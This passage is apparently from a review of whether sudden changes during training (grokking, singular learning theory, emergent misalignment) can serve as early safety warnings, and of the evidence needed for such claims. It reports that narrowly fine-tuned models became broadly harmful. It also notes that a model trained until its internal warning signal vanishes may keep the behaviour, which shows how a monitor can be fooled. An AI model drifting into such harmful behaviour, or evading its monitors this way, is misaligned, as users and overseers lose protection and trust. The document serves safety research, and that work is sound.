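Developers can get earlier warnings by scoring the separate steps of a dangerous task, with enough attempts to detect rare successes. They can also fine-tune smaller models on the task. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Snell and colleagues in which fine-tuning made some abilities appear at smaller sizes. The experiments described here used arithmetic, grammar and exam questions, so developers would still need to check such forecasts against dangerous tasks. They would do this by recording a prediction before training each larger model and comparing it with the result.

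## Phase transitions in training and fine-tuning as safety signals

A single network can also change suddenly during training. If harmful behaviour appears this way, occasional tests could miss its onset, but a change inside the network might come first and serve as a warning. The best-understood sudden change occurs in small networks that learn arithmetic.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, arithmetic in which results wrap around like hours on a clock. They trained it on half of all possible equations and tested it on the rest. The network fitted the training equations almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of solving new ones until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to solve nearly all of them. They called this late jump grokking.

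The delay depends on the amount of data. On a task about combining permutations, a network trained on 25 to 30 percent of the equations could generalise, but each percentage point of data removed raised the median training time by 40 to 50 percent. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that some researchers have proposed a "critical dataset size", which would make the amount of data a control parameter.

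A minimum dataset size does not establish a phase transition, though. If training time grows by 45 percent for each percentage point of data removed, it remains finite at every dataset size, and the apparent minimum depends on how long the researchers keep training. Ten times as many steps would lower that minimum by about six points, whereas extra steps would not help below a true threshold. Power and colleagues also used the modulus 97 for all their modular tasks, so their results cannot show whether the change gets sharper as the problem gets larger.

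Grokking does not require a neural network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and other simple statistical models. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on image, language and molecule data and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. They trace it to a mismatch in how training and test loss depend on the size of the weights.

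### Gradual progress beneath the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It was a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. The network represents each number as a position on a circle, so that addition becomes rotation. For each possible answer c to the sum a + b, it computes

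cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is largest when c is correct. With a single frequency k, some wrong answers score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The network combines five frequencies, which separates the answers more clearly.

Nanda and colleagues then went back through training and measured how well the network did with only those five frequencies and without them. It memorised the training sums in the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the data). From then until epoch 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but the network relied more and more on the five frequencies. Test loss then fell suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, was removing the memorised answers.

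A sudden change in behaviour can therefore follow a long, gradual change inside the network. That is encouraging for monitoring, but these measures rely on knowing the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. The 56 possible frequencies form about 3.8 million sets of five. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and apply them retroactively.

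Two other measurements can be made without such knowledge, but neither gives a clear warning. The network's frequencies became much sparser only during the jump. The total size of the weights fell smoothly beforehand, but weight decay can also shrink the weights of a network that never generalises. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will happen.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between memorising and a general algorithm. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, but the algorithm needs weights of about the same size for any number of examples, so weight decay favours the algorithm only when there is enough data. They predicted that a network that had grokked would return to memorising if training continued on too little data, and experiments then confirmed this. This successful prediction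 is better evidence for a threshold in dataset size than the delayed jump in test accuracy is.

### Two solutions exchange places

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes a similar competition in more general terms. It concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive.

The theory measures a solution's complexity with the local learning coefficient, λ. Near the solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v. If the loss rises as u² + v², the low-loss region is a disc with area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If it rises as (u + v)², a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other, so the region is a strip with area proportional to √ε, and λ = 1/2. A lower λ means that the data constrain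 the weights less.

After n examples, weight settings whose average loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum are very improbable. The rest have a volume of about n^(−λ), and each has a probability proportional to e^(−nL), where L is the loss at the solution. Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy, which is approximately

nL + λ log n.

The solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable. With few examples, this can be a simple solution with a higher loss. As the number of examples n grows, a more accurate but more complex solution can become more probable, because the loss term in the free energy scales with n while the complexity term scales only with log n.

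Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested this on a network that squeezes six features through two hidden units and then reconstructs them. Each feature's weights form an arrow in a plane, and in the main solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7. The hexagon has a lower loss, 0.04819, but a λ of 8.5. A further constant of 2.75, which reflects an initial preference for small weights, also favours the pentagon. The two are equally probable when

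0.02055n = 1.5 ln n + 2.75,

which gives n = 601. The same formula gives the odds at other sample sizes.

| Examples, n | Odds between the two solutions |
|---|---|
| 300 | about 170 to 1 for the pentagon |
| 500 | 6 to 1 for the pentagon |
| 601 | even |
| 700 | 6 to 1 for the hexagon |
| 1,000 | about 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon |

When Chen and colleagues sampled from the actual Bayesian distribution, the exchange happened between 600 and 700 examples. This matches the prediction impressively well, but without the constant term the prediction would be about 445, and Chen and colleagues say such terms are not well understood.

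The term "phase transition" fits this exchange better than it fits grokking, because the exchange has a control parameter, n, and the formula implies that it gets sharper in larger systems. If the gaps in λ and in the constant were 100 times larger, the exchange would happen near n = 97,000, and the odds would go from 6 to 1 for one solution to 6 to 1 for the other within about 0.2 percent of that number. In the toy network, the same change takes about a third of n. But the exchange resembles a first-order transition, because both solutions are probable near the threshold. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the slow recovery and large fluctuations that would warn of a critical point.

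### Does ordinary training follow the theory?

Developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), not by Bayesian learning. When Chen and colleagues trained the toy network with SGD, the loss stayed on plateaus that matched the polygon solutions. Between plateaus it dropped suddenly while the estimated λ rose, as the theory suggests.

However, they never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, the transition that the theory had predicted so well. They point out that a high loss barrier can separate two solutions. They therefore hypothesize that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart, but that not every Bayesian transition has a counterpart in training. Their evidence was inconclusive for two of the observed transitions. The training set was also fixed at 1,000 examples, so the number of training steps stood in for the sample size n only by analogy.

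In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried the approach on a language model with about 3 million parameters. To estimate λ, they sampled weight settings near the current ones, favouring those with low loss, and measured how far the loss rose on average. They set the boundaries between training stages where the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model.

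| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | to predict the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | to continue repeated sequences |
| after 17,000 | no significant change found |

Researchers can compute λ without knowing what mechanism the network will end up learning, which is an advantage over the measures used for grokking. In a second, smaller transformer, which learned to fit linear relationships, predictions kept improving on typical inputs between steps 40,000 and 320,000 but got worse on unusually large ones. The estimated λ fell sharply over the same period, reflecting a change that an ordinary test would have missed.

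A safety team would want to know about this kind of hidden deterioration, but a falling λ does not always indicate it. In the language model, λ also fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the model was building a useful mechanism. The theory's standard examples involve only rises in λ, and Hoogland and colleagues leave the falls as an open problem. They also did not test whether changes in λ cause changes in behaviour. Using λ for early warning faces a more practical obstacle, because they found the boundaries by smoothing the λ curve after the run had finished.

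### The case for λ in alignment, and the objections

Two models can have the same training loss and still behave differently in new situations. One might have learned what its developers intended, and the other a rule that only gives the same answers on the training data. *Patterning* (2026) explains that λ determines which of two such solutions Bayesian learning favours. At equal loss, a gap of 1.5 in λ multiplies the odds by n^1.5, where n is the number of training examples, so a million examples give a factor of a billion. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares this work to the science of steam engines, which engineers needed to prevent disasters.

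The argument assumes that λ is related to the behaviour people care about. Skalse (2023), in *my criticism of singular learning theory*, objects that a low λ need not mean a simple function. Skalse's example is a model that learns polynomials, in which the coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two, and so on up to the constant term, which is a product of five. Skalse argues that, given the single data point (1, 1), f(x) = x⁴ has a lower λ than the intuitive answer, f(x) = 1, because it leaves more parameters free.

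The example needs a correction. If the data determine all five coefficients, each contributes 1/2 to λ whether the product must equal 0 or 1, so both solutions have λ = 5/2. A smaller term in the full free-energy formula, which grows only as log log n, favours x⁴. Skalse's main point still holds, because the model can still favour the less simple function, and the theory's assumptions don't exclude such models.

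Daniel Murfet, a co-author of both the toy-model and the transformer experiments, largely accepted this in the comments under the post. Murfet wrote that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well, and that its value for now is in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse agreed that it might help there, but considers the limit of infinite data, on which the theory relies, uninteresting. Murfet answered that the limit's usefulness has to be tested by experiment, and cited the toy network, where the formula worked with a few hundred examples.

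Perhaps the most obvious objection is that Bayesian learning differs from SGD. Skalse rejects it on the grounds that the two behave similarly in practice. Murfet, who defends the theory, considers the gap more serious. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also notes that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, and says attempts to track jumps in λ have only preliminary validation.

Another objection applies even to Bayesian learning. Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, points out that the theory holds the number of parameters fixed while the amount of data grows without limit, and that it requires redundant directions to be exactly flat. For example, if the loss rises as u² + v²/1,000,000, the data barely constrain v until there are roughly a million examples, and λ then rises from 1/2 to 1. Vaintrob argues that real networks are full of such nearly flat directions,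 and that the theory's approximation fails for modular addition, the standard example of grokking. On this view, λ estimates are still worth making, but their success would not confirm the theory.

### Tests on larger models

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated λ for the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true λ of a model that large, so the paper compared the estimates with how far each model could be compressed before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher estimated λ were generally harder to compress, and the relation was nearly linear over much of training. The estimates therefore measure something real. But compressing a model by rounding its weights and estimating λ by sampling nearby weights both test how the loss responds to small changes, so the two could agree even if neither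 measured λ as the theory defines it.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first used interventions to find the parts of Pythia-1B that match opening and closing brackets. Then, at 154 points in training, they checked whether the loss geometry of each of the model's 144 components changed when that component's effect on the task did.

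They found a serious problem with the usual way of estimating λ. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size, far enough to change the model's predictions. When the settings were tight enough to prevent this, its output reflected only the assumptions built into the method. They therefore restricted their own samples to the region where predictions stayed the same.

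Changes in a component's curvature then tracked changes in its causal effect, with a median correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is little help in identifying which component is changing. The number of directions that the data constrain was more specific to each component, but it did not track the growth of components that already belonged to the bracket mechanism. The model also learned the task gradually and only partly, reaching 59.5 percent accuracy on closing brackets, so the experiment does not test whether geometry can be used to predict a sudden change.

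### Emergent misalignment

None of these networks learned anything harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment*, however, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code given to users without warning. The model then gave harmful answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone does not explain it.

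Fine-tuning on other narrow datasets has the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice, sampling eight answers to each of 168 prompts on other subjects. The models gave harmful answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time, respectively.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which can push a layer's output in only one direction, was enough to make a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model broadly harmful. The adapter's direction rotated sharply over a short stretch of training steps. Harmful answers rose rapidly at the same time, most clearly when the researchers amplified the adapter's effect. They call both changes phase transitions.

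A sharp rotation does not require a threshold, however. If the adapter's vector has a fixed part and, at right angles to it, a part that doubles every ten steps, the vector turns from 11 to 79 degrees away from the fixed part in about 46 steps. In that time, the growing part goes from a fifth of the fixed part's size to five times its size. In a run of several hundred steps, this would look sudden even though the growth rate never changes. Amplifying the adapter can also make a gradual change in behaviour look more abrupt. An adapter trained on harmless advice would be a useful null model. If its direction rotated just as sharply, the rotation would be a feature of this kind of training and not a sign of misalignment.

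Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, measured the change in behaviour more thoroughly. They compared the distribution of a model's answers at different points in fine-tuning to find where it changed fastest. They also had another language model score the answers on qualities described in plain English, such as alignment and verbosity, and calculated how much of the total change each quality captured. They call these scores order parameters. The behaviour changed after the size of the gradient peaked, although people had used that peak to locate the transition.

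Their method avoids the common mistake of assuming that a sudden change in a model is a change in its alignment, when it might mostly be a change in length or style. But calling these scores order parameters assumes that there are two phases, and so far the experiments show only a fast change. Training time, the horizontal axis in these experiments, is not a control parameter, because researchers cannot hold it fixed while the model settles. The share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data would be a better candidate. Researchers could vary it, train each model until its behaviour stopped changing, and check whether the switch to broad misalignment got sharper in larger models. Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, but a finite-size scaling analysis would also have to measure how the switch changes with model size.

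### Has any signal given a warning in advance?

A fast change could still be useful for safety, whether or not it is a true phase transition, if something measurable reliably came before it. The gradient peak is a candidate because Arnold and Lörch found that it came before the change. But they found this in runs that did become misaligned. Gradients can also peak when a model learns a new format or a harmless skill, so this finding alone does not show how often a peak would be a false alarm.

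None of the studies described here chose a signal and an alarm threshold in advance and then tested them on a mix of new runs that did and did not turn harmful, so the signals' false-alarm rates are unknown. The successful predictions, of the exchange at 601 examples and of the return to memorising, were for toy tasks whose competing solutions researchers already understood, and neither involved harm.

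False alarms matter a great deal if harmful changes are rare. Suppose 1 percent of fine-tuning runs produce a misaligned model, and an alarm catches 90 percent of these but also goes off in 5 percent of harmless runs. In 1,000 runs, the alarm would go off correctly 9 times and falsely about 50 times, so only 15 percent of alarms would be correct. Measuring the false alarm rate takes many harmless runs, because a signal that gives no false alarms in 20 of them could still have a false alarm rate as high as 14 percent.

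Any internal signal also has to improve on testing the model's answers during fine-tuning. Such tests can miss an early change. If 0.1 percent of a model's answers were harmful, a test with 1,344 independent answers, the number used for each of the medical, financial and sports models, would find no harmful ones about a quarter of the time. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to a harmful answer and a harmless one is more sensitive, because the model doesn't have to produce either. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* did this for the finished models, and in nine of ten validation pairs each model had shifted towards the harmful answer. Repeating the measurement throughout fine-tuning, on both harmful and harmless data, would show whether the shift begins early enough to serve as a warning.

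## Evidential standards drawn from the cases

For each of the main cases, the table lists what researchers claimed and what evidence they had.

| Case | Claim | Control parameter | Null models run | Intervention | Size scaling | Prediction on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalanches in cortical cultures | critical, self-tuned and useful | uncertain | shuffled events; later, noise and non-critical networks that pass several tests | drugs | smaller parts of the array, same tissue | dynamic range peaks at intermediate excitability |
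| Set-point in living animals | self-tuned to criticality | uncertain | unconnected neurons that pass the exponent test | one eye blocked; sleep | none | signs of criticality return after a disturbance |
| Depth limit of untrained networks | a threshold limits training | known: weight variance | none reported | weight variance, dropout | correction for narrow layers | depth limit moves as calculated |
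| Edge of stability | self-tuned to a stability limit | known: step size | a simple constructed function behaves the same way | step size cut during training | weaker in wider networks | curvature stops at the calculated limit |
| Avalanches in untrained deep networks | critical | known: weight variance | none reported | weight variance | widths from 25 to 1,000 | susceptibility tracks which networks train |
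| Lyapunov exponents of image classifiers | critical and useful | not identified | none reported with random weights | penalty on the exponent | none | higher accuracy on unseen digits |
| Heavy-tailed weights | power law that tracks quality | not identified | random matrices | pruning guided by the exponent | matrix shape shifts the exponent | mixed, partly on selected models |
| Heavy-tailed gradient noise | power law that leads training to wide valleys | no threshold claimed | none reported | heavy-tailed noise added | none | none |
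| Jumps in ability | phase transition as models grow | model size or loss | image networks that jump under a harsh metric | metric and random seed | no sharpening shown | good for average loss, poor for jumps |
| Two solutions in a toy network | Bayesian phase transition | known: number of examples | none reported | number of examples | calculated, not tested | exchange near the calculated 601 examples |
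| Emergent misalignment | phase transition in fine-tuning | not identified | none reported with harmless data | adapter's effect amplified | several sizes, no scaling analysis | none |

The claims about the depth limit and the edge of stability hold up best, although their entries under null models contain little evidence. They depended less on null models because a calculation had given the threshold in advance and experimenters could then move it. When nobody knows the control parameter, researchers have to infer a mechanism from statistics, and most of the problems in the other cases began with that inference.

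### Say which claim the evidence supports

In a single paper, Beggs and Plenz reported a power law in cortical activity and argued that the cortex is critical, that it tunes itself to be critical, and that being critical is useful. Their evidence for the last claim was a simulation. Joining claims like this makes the whole argument look as solid as its best-supported part. Someone who gives each of the four claims a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together only a 24 percent chance.

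Researchers who claim that a system is critical also have to specify which transition they mean. *Modeling neuronal avalanches and long-range temporal correlations* raises this question for the brain, and Tian and colleagues distinguish four kinds of criticality. In one, quasi-criticality, outside input keeps the system away from the exact critical point, so its response to a small push has a finite peak instead of an infinite one. That may well describe a brain, which always receives input. But if researchers choose the kind of criticality after seeing the data, they can count a result that fails one definition as a success under another.

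Modest claims need less evidence. If "phase transition" in fine-tuning only means that a model changed quickly, a plot of its behaviour over time is enough. If it means that the model crossed a threshold between two phases, researchers have to identify the control parameter.

### Run the whole analysis on systems with a known answer

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The salmon was a null model, and it exposed the error because it went through the same procedure as a living subject. Null models for avalanches likewise need to go through the same recording and analysis as the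 neural data. Neto, Spitzner and Priesemann recorded their simulated neurons through simulated electrodes, and without that step they could not have found that overlapping electrodes hide differences in σ.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, while it ran three video games. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had a roughly power-law frequency spectrum, which some neuroscientists take as a strong sign of self-organised criticality. Engineers know how the chip works, and nothing in its design suggests a critical point.

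The choice of null model can reverse a study's conclusion. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. A language model describes each feature, and the feature's score depends on how well that description predicts where the feature is active.

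Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights, given ordinary text, often scored about as well as trained ones, especially at the larger sizes, so much of the score must come from the text or the network's design. They also fed a trained model random noise in place of each word's usual representation, and the scores were close to chance. That null model alone would have made the scores seem to measure what the network had learned.

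A null model that passes a test does not show that the original claim is false. Beggs and Timme (2012), in *Being critical of criticality in the brain*, make this point about the positive voltage peaks that Touboul and Destexhe analysed. Those peaks might follow a power law for some unrelated reason, even if the negative peaks follow one because firing spreads. This is correct, and the hypothesis could still be true, but the power law is weak evidence for it if signals without the proposed cause also produce one.

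The null model discredited a poor test and also led Heap and colleagues to a better one that distinguished trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, but not random ones, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of words.

Positive controls test whether a method can detect something known to be present. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them. Another recovered only three features but still explained about 67 percent of the variance in the data, so explained variance alone would not have revealed the failure.

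Autoencoders trained on a real language model with some of their own components frozen at random values, or held close to them, scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On targeted edits to the model, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. As in the brain dispute, the usual scores were not enough to establish that the method had found the real structure.

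### How much a passed test is worth

The value of a test for criticality depends on how often critical systems pass it, which positive controls estimate, and how often non-critical systems pass it, which null models estimate. Suppose a reader thinks a network has a 20 percent chance of being critical. Suppose also that 95 percent of critical systems pass the test, along with 60 percent of plausible non-critical ones. Among 1,000 such networks, 190 of the 200 critical ones pass, but so do 480 of the 800 others. A pass raises the chance of criticality only to 190/670, about 28 percent. If just 5 percent of non-critical systems pass, only 40 of the 800 do, and a pass raises the chance to 190/230, about 83 percent.

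Making the first test more sensitive would hardly make a pass more informative. Even if every critical network passed, a pass would raise the chance that a network is critical from 20 percent to only 29 percent. Sensitivity matters more when a network fails. A failure on the first test lowers the chance from 20 percent to 3 percent. But Carvalho and colleagues showed that recording only some of the neurons can make a critical network fail the exponent test. If that happened to 30 percent of critical networks, a failure would lower the chance only to 16 percent.

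These figures depend on which non-critical systems count as plausible. Shuffled recordings rarely pass, so a researcher who tests only those could mistake a 28 percent case for an 83 percent one. For a living cortex, neurons sharing a slow input are a much more plausible alternative than neurons firing in random order.

Passing several tests can add little evidence of criticality if the same non-critical networks pass all of them. If non-critical networks passed three such tests independently, only about 22 percent (0.6³) would pass all three, and the chance that a network passing all three is critical would rise to about 50 percent. But suppose a slow shared input produces the power law, the exponent relation and the shape collapse together, and the 60 percent of non-critical networks that pass are exactly those with this input. The same 480 non-critical networks then pass every test, so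 the second and third tests add nothing and the chance stays at about 28 percent.

Beggs and Timme accepted in 2012 that power laws alone do not establish criticality. They proposed three further kinds of evidence: moving the network through its transition, the exponent relation and the collapse of avalanche shapes. A random walk, used as a null model, passes the last two tests, and so do the unconnected neurons of Touboul and Destexhe when the fits use suitable cut-offs. Moving the network through its transition is therefore the most valuable of the three.

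### Fix the choices in advance or report them all

Yu (2022), in *Toward a Unified Analysis of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*, notes that the field still had no standard protocol for analysing avalanches after about 20 years. Analysts choose a detection threshold, a bin width and the range of sizes to fit, and any of these choices can change the result. Suppose a non-critical system has a 5 percent chance of passing with any one combination of settings. An analyst who tries ten combinations and reports the best has a 40 percent chance of finding a pass, if the results are independent. Even if critical systems always pass, the 83 percent in the previous example then falls to about 38 percent. Results from similar settings are usually correlated, which makes the drop smaller but harder to calculate.

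Automatic methods remove only some of this freedom. Yu describes software that selects the range for a power-law fit but ignores the uncertainty in that selection, which makes the exponent look too precise. A better method resamples the data and repeats the whole procedure each time, including the choice of range. Another program finds the exponent that gives the best shape collapse but cannot determine whether the shapes really collapse. Yu also allows researchers to set the fitting range by hand if the automatic result is unsatisfactory. That is reasonable for exploring data, but it restores the freedom the software was supposed to remove.

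Choosing a sensible threshold requires some knowledge of the recordings. Researchers could choose their settings on a few recordings and apply them unchanged to the rest. With too few recordings for that, they can report the results for every reasonable combination of settings, as Destexhe and Touboul did with cut-offs. Readers can then see whether a network passes the test under almost all settings or only a narrow range of them.

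The same applies to artificial networks. Ghavasieh and colleagues chose their weights by how straight the avalanche plots looked, and Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries between training stages by smoothing a finished curve. Either choice is acceptable for discovering a pattern, but testing it requires using the same settings on new networks.

### Move the control parameter and change the size

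If a power law comes from a critical point, it should weaken when something moves the system to either side of that point. Beggs and Timme suggest that the brain's control parameter is the balance between excitation and inhibition. Drugs that shift this balance in either direction disrupt the power law in slices of cortex. A process that grows until it stops at random can also produce a power law, but changing its rates does not disrupt the power law.

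One argument for brain criticality was that none of the non-critical models proposed so far showed separate phases. That argument no longer works, because the Brunel network, which Touboul and Destexhe studied later, has several regimes and produces power laws well inside one of them. Evidence for criticality therefore has to show that the power law appears near the boundary between phases and fades on both sides of it, not just that the system has both phases and a power law.

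Disrupting a system is also a poor way to find out what its parts do. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and found 186 whose loss stopped exactly one of the three games from starting. These transistors carry out basic operations and have no special connection to any game, so it would be wrong to call one of them the Donkey Kong transistor. Similarly, a drug that destroys a power law may show only that avalanches need working synapses. A gradual change in both directions is much harder to explain away if theory has predicted where the peak should be. Cohen and colleagues had such a prediction when they cut the step size, because the formula specified the curvature at which training should settle.

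Comparing systems of different sizes can distinguish a critical point from a nearby state that looks the same, but only if the system itself changes size, not just the number of electrodes recording it. Studies of language models have a different problem, because model size often serves as both the control parameter and the system size. A curve of ability against model size then cannot show whether a transition sharpens in larger systems. To test this, a study would have to vary a second setting at each model size, such as the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data.

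### Test rival mechanisms by name

Comparing a power law with a lognormal distribution tests the shape of the data, but several mechanisms can produce either shape. It is more useful to test a claim against a specific rival explanation. For neuronal avalanches, this might be a shared input that changes over seconds, and for a sudden jump in a neural network's ability, it might be a metric that requires 30 correct tokens in a row.

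*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the general problem non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the same observations equally well. More data of the same kind cannot solve it. The magnet in which every spin affects every other is an extreme case, because recordings of its spins alone could never show whether they interact or are driven by a shared field. To find out, an experimenter would have to intervene, such as by holding some spins fixed and checking whether the others respond.

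Researchers need a measurement for which rival explanations predict different results. Aitchison and colleagues made one by holding a suspected latent variable constant and checking whether Zipf's law weakened. The proposed experiment with 2-deoxyglucose would similarly test the role of slow resources in cultured neurons.

Researchers also have to test non-critical models against the data, since a critic can always invent another one. The random walk produces avalanches with a different shape from those in Friedman and colleagues' cultures, and Morrell and colleagues' model of unconnected neurons gives a value of τ that doesn't match recordings from anaesthetised rats. Both models show that the exponent test is weak, but neither fully explains the recordings.

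### Beat a simpler predictor on new models

Some claims, such as that α_W can rank models by quality, need no mechanism because they are meant to predict. They still have to predict better than a simpler measure, such as the number of layers.

A measure is hard to judge on a small collection of models. A useless measure has a 1 in 60 chance of ranking five models perfectly, if a fully reversed ranking also counts. With 28 unrelated useless measures, the chance that at least one does so is about 38 percent. Martin and colleagues had many more models, but they left out architectures for which the measure trended in the wrong direction.

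In a convincing test, researchers would choose the measure, the fitting rule and the simple baselines first, then rank models released afterwards. They should also include models that differ in more than one way, because people choosing between downloaded models have to compare such models, and because α_W became less reliable when Martin and Mahoney pooled networks of different depths.

### What networks make easier, and what they do not

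Brain researchers often have good reasons for incomplete evidence. They can record only a tiny share of the neurons, drugs have side effects, and they cannot grow the same animal twice. With an artificial network, researchers can record every unit, change a single weight in an exact copy, or train the same design again from a new random start.

Many null models also take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists shuffled labels, networks with one block of weights reset, and random rotations of a layer's activity, several of which need no more than a single pass through the network. Twenty random versions are enough in principle to reach a p-value below 0.05, because the smallest possible p-value with 20 is 1/21. So there is little excuse for leaving out a random-weights control when analysing 80 published image classifiers.

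Retraining large language models is expensive, and Zhao and colleagues could not afford to repeat it in full. Copying a trained model does not solve this problem, because even a thousand copies come from a single training run.

Complete access to a system does not guarantee understanding it. Jonas and Kording had a perfect wiring diagram of a microprocessor and could record every transistor, but standard neuroscience methods still did not recover how the chip processes information. They recommend trying methods on such systems first, since a method that fails on a simple processor is unlikely to succeed on a brain. Researchers can likewise test methods for neural networks on small models whose algorithm is already known, such as the one that adds numbers modulo 113.

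Networks also change much faster than brains. A rat's visual cortex today works much as it did in 2003, so laboratories can spend decades checking a claim about it. A claim about one network design may be correct but of little use by the time others have checked it. New training methods can break a correlation even when the design stays the same. Results may also not carry over between existing models. For example, one feature detected poisoned adapters much better on one base model than on another. Researchers should therefore publish the test in a form that others can rerun on each new model. Earlier successes are a good reason to run the test again, but they don't make it unnecessary.

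### Match the evidence to the use in safety

Pursuing a research lead requires little evidence, because a wrong lead mainly wastes the researchers' time. For example, a power law in a language model's activity may justify a few days of work with null models.

A monitor needs measured error rates on new training runs, both harmful and harmless, whether or not it detects a true phase transition. The monitor in the earlier example caught 90 percent of harmful runs, but only 15 percent of its alarms were correct. That could be acceptable if an alarm leads to an extra hour of testing, but not if it cancels a month of training. Staff may also start to ignore alarms that are usually wrong.

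Releasing a model because the same monitor stayed silent requires much stronger evidence. When the alarm stays silent, about one run in 940 is still harmful, compared with one in 100 before the test. If releasing a harmful model does 10,000 times as much damage as delaying a harmless one, the developer should release only when the chance of harm is below about 1 in 10,000. That would require an alarm that misses no more than about 1 percent of harmful runs. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 320 harmful test runs with no misses, and those runs would have to resemble the harmful models that developers might produce by accident. No signal described here comes near that standard. A developer would need other grounds for release, such as direct tests of the model's behaviour, and those tests need measured error rates too.

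False reassurance is a particular danger when developers train a model to improve a signal. Halving all of a classifier's outputs lowers its Lyapunov exponent without changing any classification. Likewise, training a model until an internal warning disappears might change the measurement but not the behaviour. A signal used in release decisions therefore has to be tested again after any training that could affect it, including training meant to improve safety.

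### Would strict standards stifle young theories?

The 2003 avalanche study would have failed most of these standards. Beggs and Plenz were not certain what the control parameter was, could not change the size of the cortex, and had no simulations of shared input. But new theories often begin with a pattern that nobody can yet explain, and if journals had rejected the paper for these shortcomings, researchers might never have done the drug experiments and dynamic range measurements that provide better evidence.

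These standards limit what a paper can conclude, but a paper that falls short of them can still be published. The same data could have supported a paper that reported a power law in neural cultures and proposed criticality as one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its recommendations, because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. The exemption should end when someone uses the hypothesis to explain a disease or approve a model.

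The standards also do not require a finished theory. Cohen and colleagues could not explain why curvature rises during training, and Schoenholz and colleagues could not explain why networks train up to six times the depth scale. Both groups made predictions that could have failed, and their main results have lasted.

Weak evidential standards can hold back a young theory, as strict ones can. Unconnected neurons that share a slowly changing firing rate are simple to simulate, and an early comparison with them could have led researchers to interventions years sooner. Strict standards are a greater obstacle in research on living brains, where some of the necessary experiments are impossible. Researchers there should run the checks they can and make a weaker claim. Those who study artificial networks can run most of the checks before they publish.
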